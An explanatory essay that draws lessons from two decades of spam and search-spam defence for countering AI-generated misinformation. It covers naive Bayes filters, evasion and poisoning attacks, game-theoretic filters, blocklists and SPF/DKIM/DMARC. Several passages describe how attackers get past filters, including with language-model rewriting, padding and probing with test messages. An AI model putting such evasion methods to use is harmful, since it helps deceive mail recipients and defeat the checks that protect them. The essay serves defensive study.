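# Lessons from spam and search manipulation for defending against AI-generated deception

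## Spam, search manipulation and AI-generated deception as one kind of problem

Spam is unsolicited e-mail sent in bulk, usually to sell a product or defraud its recipients. Web spam, its counterpart in search engines, consists of pages or links made to gain an unearned search rank. E-mail providers and search companies have fought both for more than two decades, against opponents who study each new defence and change their methods to get round it. People trying to stop misinformation campaigns that use generative AI now face similar opponents. Several of the tools available to them, such as detectors and signed records of a file's origin, resemble tools that e-mail providers and search companies have already tried.

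Researchers needed a working definition of spam before they could measure it. The computer scientists Cormack and Lynam, quoted in Brunton's history *Spam* (2013), defined it as unwanted e-mail sent indiscriminately by a sender with no current relationship to the recipient. *The facts of spam* (Garfinkel, 1998) describes a typical early case, in which a marketing company in Spokane, Washington, sent 150,000 messages in seven weeks and recruited 31 distributors for a "nutrient line" and similar products.

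*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance in a search engine than its true value justifies. Its example is a search for "Kaiser pharmacy", as might be made by someone looking for a pharmacy of the American health-care group Kaiser Permanente. The second result at a major search engine was a page from a spam site. The site's owner had repeated a few lines of dictionary definitions across thousands of pages, each linking to dozens of others.

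An AI-enabled misinformation campaign is a coordinated set of false or misleading messages, pages or accounts that one operator runs for one purpose, using text, images or voices from a generative model. For example, an operator could have a language model write several hundred posts, each in the voice of a local resident who found the polling station closed, and publish them through several hundred accounts. No two posts would have the same wording, and the whole set would take an afternoon to produce.

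*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) proposes a definition of spam broad enough to cover junk mail, web spam and influence campaigns: an attempt to manipulate a "techno-social system" by injecting unwanted content that steers people, or the system itself, to the spammer's advantage. Its examples include e-mail, fake reviews, automated social media accounts and false news sites. Such a broad definition is little help in deciding how to stop any of them, but it shows that their operators all have to get content past an automated gatekeeper and then influence a human reader. Brunton's line about search spam, "The robot can be tricked, and the human reached" (quoted in a Jotwell review), describes both steps.

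### Detectors and the people who work against them

The gatekeeper usually relies on a detector, a program that scores how likely each item is to be spam or, in newer tools, AI-generated. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the system blocks, labels or demotes items that score above it. The threshold in use, together with the resulting error rates, is called the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also more legitimate mail.

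A detector's detection rate is the share of unwanted items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are unwanted. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted. It depends on the base rate as well as the detector, because when unwanted items are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged items are legitimate.

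Blocking a real message usually does more harm than letting spam through. According to Brunton, a user needs an average of 4.4 seconds to identify and discard a spam message, whereas a wrongly blocked message might be a job offer. Mail filters therefore tend to let doubtful messages through, and spammers exploit this leniency.

Attackers can defeat a detector by evasion, which means changing a message, page or file so that the detector misses it, or by poisoning, which means corrupting the data or feedback from which the detector learns. After word-counting filters became common, some spammers did both with the same mail. They used computers to cut up novels and poems, then pasted the scraps into their messages. The innocent words could evade the filter by pulling a message's score below the threshold. If the recipient then reported the message as spam, those words poisoned the filter, which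 began to count words such as "laughed" against everyone's legitimate mail. Brunton likens this to taking words hostage. A defender can often answer evasion by training the filter on newer examples, but in poisoning the attacker supplies some of those examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accordingly treats evasion and poisoning as separate kinds of attack. According to the OECD's summary, it also classifies attackers by their goals, access and knowledge of the learning process.

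A fixed test set is a collection of labelled examples that stays the same each time a detector is tested. An adaptive opponent observes the defence and changes methods to get past it, so a high detection rate on the fixed set may not last. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes this happening at Hotmail, Microsoft's e-mail service. Certain techniques worked well on a broad range of historical mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Brunton recounts that the operators of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam from 2007, also ran their own tests, using accounts at ordinary mail services to check that new message templates could pass the filters.

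### From the Arpanet to generated text

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed more than 400 users of the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet, an invitation to see a new line of computers. The military agency that ran the network called the message "a flagrant violation" and complained to Thuerk's boss. Templeton, who reproduces the message in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, thinks the reaction put others off for years. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services to more than 6,000 Usenet discussion groups at once. Cranor and LaMacchia analysed mail logs at AT&T and Lucent for *Spam!* (1998) and found that spam's share of incoming internet mail rose from 5% in April 1997 to 15% that September. Goodman and colleagues put it at roughly 10% of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007. These are rough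 estimates from different places, but both sources show spam's share rising.

Spammers began targeting search rankings in the late 1990s, as people came to rely on search engines and a high position became worth money. Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* described Google as a prototype that made heavy use of the links between pages, and spammers learned to manufacture links as well as words. Ferrara dates search spam to 1998 and false news as a form of spam to 2016. After late 2022, chatbots made it easy for anyone to produce fluent text in bulk. In March 2024, Google (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people, software or both made them. Google made explicit in May 2026 that its spam policies also cover the AI-written answers in its search results, according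 to the trade publication PPC Land. E-mail spam also persists, and the security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of e-mail traffic in 2025 as spam, based on its own telemetry.

### Two readings of this history

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, who built and tested spam filters, gave a fairly optimistic account. By 2007 most mail was spam, but only a small fraction of that spam reached anyone's inbox, and most users found it a tolerable annoyance. Pew Research Center (2003) had already found that 59% of e-mail users called spam "annoying, but not a big problem", while 27% called it a big one. According to the summary line of *Spam and the Ongoing Battle For the Inbox*, researchers were "several steps ahead, so far". But Goodman and his colleagues could not tell whether spam was getting harder to stop or whether spammers were only rotating from one trick to another.

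In Brunton's history, spam keeps changing and the scientists usually respond late. One early group of filter designers built in the assumptions that junk mail rarely has attachments and almost never comes from university addresses, and about a decade later both were useless. *Scientific American*, introducing excerpts from Brunton's book, described a "constantly losing battle", but Brunton's own verdict is milder, that the defenders both won and lost. The programmer Paul Graham had popularised filters that learn from each user's own mail, and these filters, together with new laws, all but wiped out the marketers who sold cheap goods by bulk mail. The criminals who remained moved on to phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), identity theft and malicious software, where one successful message could bring in thousands of dollars instead of five or ten. They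 sent their mail from networks of other people's infected computers, at almost no cost. Filtering had removed the spammers it was best at stopping and left a trade "far harder to control".

In *Book review*, a specialist's assessment of Brunton's history, Grooten (2017) finds that both accounts hold for the years after 2003, when spam became a proper criminal enterprise while better algorithms kept e-mail usable. That seems right, because Goodman and colleagues were mainly judging what reached the inbox, while Brunton was following what the senders did next. Kaspersky's figure for 2025 is consistent with both accounts, since nearly half of all mail is still spam and people still use e-mail.

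The optimistic reading is the harder of the two to apply to deception, because it relies on what users notice. Someone who receives an advertisement for pills recognises it and can complain, but a reader who believes a false story doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A low level of annoyance would therefore be poor evidence that a defence against misinformation was working.

### Three questions about the comparison

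How well lessons from spam apply to misinformation depends on whether misinformation can be labeled as clearly as spam, whether the people behind it need to make money, and whether one gatekeeper sees all the traffic.

The line between spam and legitimate mail was never perfectly clear. Cranor told Garfinkel that one complaint at AT&T concerned an advertisement for a Baptist youth conference. If the sender had mailed it to everybody on the internet, it was spam, but the researchers knew only that one user had received it, and that user might have been a Baptist who had asked for such news. Cormack and Lynam had the same problem with the e-mail archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, which US regulators had made public. They first marked many sports betting pools, stock tips and religious bulk mailings as spam, but later suspected that they had been wrong. Staff at the Houston firm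 bet on games and promised to pray for one another, and some of these messages were ordinary office mail.

Still, the researchers in these cases lacked a plain fact about the sender and the recipient, which the recipient could have supplied. With misinformation, the recipient is often the person least able to supply the missing facts. Someone has to establish that a claim is false, or that accounts which look independent belong to one operator, and a campaign can rely heavily on true stories that it promotes selectively. Knowing that a machine wrote the text doesn't show whether it is deceptive either, since honest people use language models and people can write deceptive text without them. Google's policy on mass-produced pages avoids that difficulty by using the pages' purpose and value to users as the test, but someone then has to judge both.

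Because spammers wanted money, the defenders of e-mail had an easier goal than perfect detection. "The spammers are businessmen," Graham wrote, and a filter only had to push the response rate low enough that sending spam was no longer worthwhile. The sponsor of an influence campaign may expect no revenue from it. Brunton describes an early case of spammers' tools being used for politics. In April 2007, after the Estonian government removed a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn, floods of automated traffic knocked ministries, banks and newspapers offline, and the newspaper *Postimees* also filled up with comment spam. Lower response rates would not have discouraged the attackers, because they weren't selling anything.

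Large mail providers also had a very good view of spam. Hotmail could pool information about hundreds of millions of users and, according to Goodman and colleagues, asked more than 100,000 volunteers every day to label a message they had received as spam or good. Defenders on the open web were already in a weaker position. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out that extra pages cost next to nothing to create and that there is no central authority on which to build a system of trust, so some defenders fell back on scarce resources such as domain names and internet addresses. The operator of a misinformation campaign can put a story on a new website, push it from accounts on several social networks and let readers forward it in private chats. Each company then sees only a fragment of the campaign, which may look like a few dozen people sharing a link.

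## Filtering messages by their content

A content filter judges a message by what it contains, mainly its words. In 1997, Heckerman and other Microsoft researchers began building filters that learn from examples. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recall that 20 users collected and labelled their own mail by hand for the first filter Microsoft shipped, and that nobody updated the filter for many months. This was good enough at the time because spam hardly changed, and words such as "free" and "money" continued to distinguish it from legitimate mail. For the essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Paul Graham trained such a filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. According to a history of spam filtering on the site 150sec, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

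### How a naive Bayes filter reaches a verdict

Graham's filter used naive Bayes, a method that needs little more than counting. It starts from mail that people have already sorted. Suppose a user has labelled 800 messages as spam and 200 as legitimate. Before the filter checks any words, the odds that the next message is spam are 800 to 200, or 4:1.

The filter then counts how many messages of each kind contain each word. If "pills" occurs in 80 of the 800 spam messages (10%) and in 2 of the 200 legitimate ones (1%), it is ten times commoner in spam. That figure, the word's rate in spam divided by its rate in legitimate mail, is its likelihood ratio. "Meeting" occurs in 2% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail, and "agenda" in 1% and 10%, so each of them has a ratio of one tenth. When a new message arrives, the filter multiplies:

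odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of the first word × ratio of the second word × …

If a filter starts with odds of 4:1 that a message is spam, and the word "pills" multiplies them by 10, a message containing "pills" has odds of 40:1, or a probability of about 98%. If the spammer adds "meeting", the odds fall to 4:1. Adding "agenda" as well lowers them to 0.4:1, a probability of about 29%, even though the message still contains the same offer of pills.

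A filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) derives this threshold from the penalty for each kind of mistake. In one of its settings, the filter gains 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 1 for delivering spam and loses 10 for blocking a legitimate message. At spam odds of r to 1, blocking scores r − 10 and delivering scores 1 − r, so blocking is better only when r is above 5.5. The advertisement at 40:1 is therefore blocked, but adding one innocent word lowers its odds to 4:1 and gets it delivered. A larger penalty for blocking legitimate mail raises the threshold, so spammers need less padding. If the penalty is 100 points, the threshold is 50.5:1 and the advertisement gets through without any.

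The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. In office mail, "meeting" and "agenda" often appear together, so the second adds little evidence to the first, but the filter counts both in full. It also ignores word order and whether the words are related. Programmers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, which gives each word a fixed weight, positive for spammy words and negative for innocent ones. A spammer can therefore get a message through by adding enough innocent words to outweigh the spammy ones.

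### Disguised words and innocent padding

Spammers first hid the words with large positive weights. They split "free" with an HTML comment, which a mail program does not display, or wrote one of its letters as a numeric code that the program turns back into the letter. The word looked normal to the reader but reached the filter in fragments. Working out how each message would look on the screen took too much computing time for filters on busy mail servers.

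Character encoding appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003, and in 0% by 2004. Legitimate mail almost never encodes an ordinary "e", so the encoding became a sign of spam once Goodman and colleagues and others started looking for it. Breaking words up with comments and other tags rose from 7% to 15% of spam over the same period, because spammers could do it in many ways and some were hard to detect. Spammers watched which messages got through and switched to the tricks that still worked.

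One kind of filter avoided the problem by not dividing messages into words. It built one compression model from known spam and another from good mail, then checked which compressed a new message better. Because it worked on a stream of bits, changing how a word was spelled or encoded had little effect on it. Goodman and colleagues were surprised to find it more effective than the usual learning methods, and could not fully explain why. But its models were large and could contain pieces of people's real mail, so it suited a personal filter better than one a company distributes to everybody.

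Padding was harder to deal with. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much padding a spammer needed. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. The maximum entropy filter adjusts the weights of all its words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' mistakes and disagreements in labelling.

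Adding random dictionary words made a message more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a sign of spam. Adding the most frequent words in news articles, conversation and other ordinary English worked, but a spammer usually needed over a thousand of them. Words that were common in ordinary English but absent from spam worked much better, and a spammer could compile a list of them from public sources without testing any messages on the filter. A spammer who could send test messages did better still, by finding a message that the filter only just blocked, then adding one candidate word at a time to see whether it got through. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

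| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, and keeping the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, and keeping the best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but an attacker could get spam past it with nine well-chosen words. It gave some words very large weights, which improved its accuracy on ordinary mail but also helped attackers. A provider that compared the filters' accuracy only on ordinary mail would have picked the one that was easier for attackers to beat by testing.

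To test a filter, spammers needed to know which messages got through. At the large providers, they could open accounts and check the inbox. For other recipients, according to 150sec, they used a tracking pixel, an invisible image that the mail program fetched from the spammer's server when somebody opened the message. Each variant carried its own image, so the spammer learned which variants people had received. In response, mail programs stopped loading remote images automatically, and many still ask first.

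### Randomised copies and pictures of text

Because spam is sent in bulk, filters can catch it by looking for messages that resemble known spam. A similarity-matching filter collects this known spam from sources such as trap addresses, which should receive no legitimate mail. This method doesn't require identifying what makes a message spammy. Spammers responded by varying every copy. Researchers at AOL then tried computing several fingerprints, or hashes, for each message, so that a random change might alter some and leave others intact. A group at IBM used methods from bioinformatics to find sequences that recur in spam but not in legitimate mail.

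Matching worked best when combined with a learning filter. Against a learning filter alone, a spammer can find one message that gets through and send it to hundreds of millions of people. Matching forces the spammer to vary each copy while keeping every variant below the learning filter's threshold.

Image spam put the advertisement in a picture of text and filled the message itself with random, innocuous text. The randomness defeated matching, and the innocuous wording defeated the word weights. Software for reading text in images was too slow for mail servers. At first spammers kept the pictures on the web and put only a link in the message, so many providers blocked web images. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the mail. These pictures were identical across millions of messages, so providers began to match them. Spammers responded by randomising the pictures, and some cut them into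 pieces that the mail program reassembled on the screen. In 2007, Goodman and colleagues still counted such messages among the hardest to identify automatically.

### Poisoned training data

Filters learned continuously from mail that users labelled, so innocent words in spam could also poison them, as the cut-up novels had done. Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured the effect on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable by filling them with dictionary words. A focused attack, which required the attacker to know a particular message the victim was expecting well, kept that message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

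An invented example suggests how a few attack messages could make a filter misjudge legitimate mail. Suppose "reconciliation" occurs in 2 of 200 legitimate messages (1%) and in none of the 800 spam messages, which makes it strong evidence of legitimate mail. Ten attack messages then arrive, each containing thousands of ordinary words, including "reconciliation", and the user correctly labels all ten as spam. The word now occurs in 10 of 810 spam messages (1.2%), so the filter treats it as weak evidence of spam. One such word has little effect, but thirty of them in a long business letter would multiply the odds of spam by more than 500.

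The labels in this attack are all correct, so checking whether users are honest would not help. One defence, as 150sec explains, is to train the filter with and without each new message and discard any message that lowers its accuracy on a held-back set. The extra training for every incoming message took too much computation at scale. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two proposals that need less computation. A filter can ignore common words, or it can treat a word as neutral when an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Both leave the filter relying on vocabulary peculiar to one person, such as the names of colleagues and projects, which suits a filter that learns from a single inbox. Hotmail's volunteers each labelled too few messages for that, so Lowd and Meek had trained one filter for everybody.

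### Why retraining and combined filters held up

Lowd and Meek considered several defenses against padding and found that only frequent retraining was effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could turn the list into plausible text. Two decades ago, they suggested that a spammer might use a language model to write the sentences. A filter could also deliberately give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer would then send more tests and average the results, and ordinary users would have to deal with the extra errors.

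In Lowd and Meek's experiment, padding spam with words found by testing cut the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages, added the set to the training data and duplicated it to give it extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack. However, the padding in the test came from the same word lists as the padding in the new training data, so the experiment did not show how the filters would handle new words. A spammer with a new list would get more spam through again until users had labelled enough examples. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding new words.

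By 2007, Hotmail could train a filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour, using new examples supplied by more than 100,000 volunteers a day. Goodman and colleagues also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Better algorithms helped too, and methods that adjust all the weights together let through as little as half as much spam as naive Bayes. That gain would not have lasted with old training data, because spammers could quickly exploit the larger weights.

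Filters that combined several methods lasted because changes that beat one method made another harder to beat. If a filter checked only one feature, such as encoded letters, spammers could evade it by dropping that feature. A filter that weighed words, matched copies and examined images made spammers satisfy several conditions in every message, and retraining kept changing those conditions. Image spam showed that combined filters could still be beaten, but it took spammers far more work than misspelling a word and gave providers new features to match.

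Both defences favoured large providers. *Agentic AI* (2026), which uses spam filtering as one of its historical cases, describes a shift from blocklists that administrators maintained together to classifiers trained on the pooled mail of many organisations. It finds that the large providers' advantage grew as the data accumulated.

Pooling made filters easier for spammers to study from outside. A personal filter's weights depend on one person's mail, but at a large provider one filter protects hundreds of millions of inboxes, and anyone can open an account to test it.

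### Three theories of an opponent who responds

Most learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data. Methods for data that drift over time drop that assumption but treat the change as unrelated to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues instead described filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer gains something from each delivered message but loses something with each change to it, because an advertisement altered too much no longer sells. The spammer's best move is to get the message below the filter's spam threshold with the smallest possible loss, provided that this loss is less than the gain from delivery. For each message it receives, the filter then identifies the spam messages that such a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds their probabilities when calculating how likely the message is to be spam.

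The test used mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

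Those results are a best case, since the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter was designed to predict. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the original filter in full and that nobody has poisoned the training data. When the researchers let the two sides keep taking turns, the contest never settled. The filter began to treat padding words as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, the spammer used them again. Goodman and colleagues had wondered whether real spammers were merely rotating their tricks, as the simulated spammer did in this small model.

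Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, can send any number of tests, and wants a deliverable message as close as possible to the ideal advertisement. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that the number of tests this takes grows only polynomially with the number of words, so it stays manageable where trying every combination would not. If every change counts equally, the spammer can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from the delivered message and brings it closer to the advertisement by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, for as long as the filter lets the result through. The spammer can do this without fully learning the filter's weights.

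On the Hotmail data, with a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 tests against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a full dictionary, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. The messages the attack found never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the spammer could not find a starting point. The theory assumes that the filter does not change and that the spammer knows roughly which features it examines. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained.

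Having to send this many test messages can deter some attackers. The same two researchers pointed out in their study of padding that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable for someone who wants to reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 inboxes. A provider can make testing harder by limiting how often a stranger can test its filter, but this protection is lost if it publishes a detector that anyone can run at home.

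*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models filtering as a game in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. A mail provider is roughly in the position of the first player, because its filter is already running when spammers start to probe it. The provider should therefore choose the filter that will do best after the spammer's best response, which may not be the one that does best on past mail. This approach assumes that the spammer sees the filter, acts rationally and has incentives that the provider can describe. It does not assume that the spammer wants the worst outcome for the provider. A fraudster wants money, so it is too pessimistic to design the filter for an enemy who only wants to do damage.

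Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each of four mail collections, then tested them on later messages. Their best version did significantly better than a standard method, the support vector machine, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It did better than an earlier game-theoretic filter, which assumes both sides move at once, in only 16 comparisons and worse in 14. A version built for a purely hostile opponent did worse than both. The gains were small on a collection that spanned about three months, and on the collection where they varied the amount of training data, the advantage shrank as the data grew. Large numbers of fresh labels apparently provide much of the same benefit. The spammers in these collections were also responding to other people's filters, so the tests measure how well the method copes with change over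 time more than how well it copes with an opponent targeting that particular filter.

In the models of Dalvi and of Brückner, a penalty for changing the message restrains the spammer. Someone selling pills has to mention pills eventually. But the operator of an influence campaign who wants voters to distrust an election can use many different stories, and if one wording works as well as another, changing it carries almost no penalty.

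### Filters facing AI-written mail

Language models have made rewording easy for spammers too. Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that models had generated at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. Their figure for business e-mail compromise was 14%, according to Wang (2025) in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. In that kind of fraud, a message typically asks a senior employee, such as a finance director, to transfer money.

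Nobody can be certain whether a model wrote a given message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* therefore assumes that people wrote the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and uses that mail to measure how often its detectors wrongly flag human writing. It reports that the generated messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of one another, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording got past defences and drew more clicks.

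The sample consisted of mail that Barracuda had already detected, so it leaves out whatever got through. If generated spam evades filters more often than other spam, its true share is higher than 51%, and if filters catch it more easily, the share is lower. Hao told Wang that better writing makes spam harder to detect, which is plausible but cannot be tested with this data.

Laboratory results are mixed. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that detectors, including Gmail's filter, did worse on phishing messages after a language model had rephrased them.

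*PiMRef* (2025) reports that phishing emails a model had tailored to the victim's profile evaded almost all the detectors tested. By contrast, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that identified 98.96% of model-written phishing. Such high scores depend heavily on the test messages. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 phishing messages but kept only 88, because the models' safeguards had made many of the others unconvincing. An attacker would have kept generating messages until they were convincing.

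A small test of commercial filters shows why a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In a study summarised by Teesside University, researchers sent 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4 to three mail services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%, but Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of the legitimate AI-written messages. In naive Bayes terms, a Yahoo flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 to 1.6, which makes it much weaker evidence than the word "pills" in the invented example.

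Language models can also serve as filters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, detected 97.25% of phishing messages in the study's larger dataset with no false positives. In the same study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated phishing emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. Personal detail seems to matter more than fluent prose. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that tailored messages had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. Tailoring also weakens similarity matching, because each recipient can get a different text.

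Old evasion tricks still work against AI-based filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing messages that were padded with hidden harmless text and got past both traditional and AI-based filters. Attackers can now also buy a kit that checks messages against spam filters and rewrites the ones they block, according to Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026). Goodman and colleagues suspected in 2007 that there might be too many ways to disguise content. By then, many researchers had turned to things that are harder for a sender to hide, beginning with the address of the machine that sent the mail.

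## Checking who sent a message

A spammer can reword an advertisement endlessly but still has to send it from a computer with an IP address, its number on the internet. To deliver the message, that computer connects to the recipient's mail server, which needs the address to reply. The spammer can write anything in the message, including the name in the From line, but a false IP address usually doesn't work, because the server's replies go to someone else's machine and the connection fails. The server can also check the address quickly, before it accepts the message.

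### Blocklists of network addresses

In 1997 the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of addresses that had sent them spam. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), other network managers soon wanted to use it. Rand and Vixie first distributed the list as a feed for routers, then through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into IP addresses. Mail servers already used the DNS constantly, and the DNS version of the list quickly became more popular.

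Suppose the operator of a list named blocklist.example wants to add the address 192.0.2.99. The operator reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of the list to the end and publishes a DNS entry for 99.2.0.192.blocklist.example. When a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses the list, the server builds the same name and looks it up. It finds an entry only if the address is listed, and a second record may give the reason for the listing. The server can refuse connections from listed addresses, or it can add the result to a score that also takes the words of the message into account.

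Spammers responded by changing addresses quickly. In 2007 most list operators updated their lists every hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then moved to another. Others rented networks of home computers, known as botnets, from specialists who had infected the machines with malicious software that gave them full control. Many of these addresses would have belonged to households that had never sent spam. At least one botnet operator charged $3 a month for each computer.

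Some internet providers stopped their customers' computers from sending mail directly by blocking outgoing traffic on port 25, the channel that mail servers use. In one case, spammers got round the block because it did not cover incoming traffic. They sent the outgoing traffic from unblocked machines but gave a blocked machine's IP address as the source, and the blocked machine received the replies. The mail appeared to come from the blocked machine, which could not have sent it. Spammers could therefore forge even an IP address, but only if they controlled both machines.

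Levine also describes lists of all the addresses that a provider assigns temporarily to its dial-up and similar customers. Such a list hardly changes from day to day, whereas a list of known spamming addresses may change every few minutes. A list of temporary addresses can block an infected home computer before it has sent anything, but it also blocks hobbyists who run mail servers at home.

Other innocent senders lost mail. A company could take over an address that was already on a list, or share one with a spammer. Some operators listed whole ranges of addresses, which cut off a provider or a region along with the spammer, and *Agentic AI* reports that critics called this "digital redlining". Mail servers that used a list also depended on its operator. Levine reports that some operators shut their lists down by listing every address on the internet. In another case, somebody registered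 an abandoned list's lapsed domain and pointed every name in it to a web server, so any mail server still using the list would have found every sender listed.

An IP address is a poor basis for a sender's reputation because it can change hands, several senders can share it, and a spammer can rent many more. A business usually keeps its domain name for years, but email originally had no way to check that a message came from the domain in its From line. Early cryptographic systems could have provided this check by certifying individual people, but they proved too hard to deploy. Some proposals would have required every internet user to go to the post office and pay for a certificate. Later systems checked only the domain, using data published in the DNS, so individual users did not have to do anything.

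### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Suppose an online shop, shop.example, sends an order confirmation through a mailing company, mailer.example. The message has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the From address, which is at shop.example. The sending server gives the other, the envelope address, when it connects. This address is at mailer.example, and undeliverable mail returns to it.

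The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the envelope address. The receiving server looks up a mailer.example DNS record that lists the IP addresses allowed to send the domain's mail. If the connecting computer has one of those addresses, SPF passes. The result applies only to mailer.example, a name the recipient may never see.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature to a message. The sending server computes a short fingerprint of the message body, then uses a private key to sign the fingerprint and selected header lines, including the From line. It attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way. The signing domain doesn't have to match the From line, so mailer.example could sign the shop's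 mail in its own name.

A forger could therefore pass both checks with their own domain while writing shop.example in the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), closes this gap with a requirement called alignment. The receiving server looks up the DMARC policy of the domain in the From line, then compares that domain with the ones that passed SPF and DKIM. Strict alignment requires identical names, while relaxed alignment also accepts another name under the same organisation's domain, such as news.shop.example. A message passes DMARC if either check has passed for an aligned domain.

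The table shows how this works for six messages. The first five have shop.example in the From line.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mailing company signs as shop.example | Passes for mailer.example | Passes for shop.example | Pass |
| The mailing company signs as itself | Passes for mailer.example | Passes for mailer.example | Fail |
| A forger uses forger.example for the envelope and signature | Passes for forger.example | Passes for forger.example | Fail |
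| A university server forwards the shop's signed message unchanged | Fails, because the server is not on the mailing company's list | Passes for shop.example | Pass |
| A discussion list adds a footer to the shop's message | Passes for the list's domain | Fails, because the body has changed | Fail |
| A forger registers shop-orders.example and puts it in the From line | Passes for shop-orders.example | Passes for shop-orders.example | Pass |

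A domain's owner can use its DMARC policy to ask receivers to take no special action on a message that fails ("none"), to treat it as suspicious ("quarantine"), which usually means the spam folder, or to refuse it ("reject"). Receivers do not have to comply, because some legitimate messages fail, as the mailing company's and the discussion list's do in the table. Receivers can also send the owner regular reports on mail that uses the domain. An owner can start with "none", use the reports to find forgotten services that send mail in its name, correct their settings and then move to "reject".

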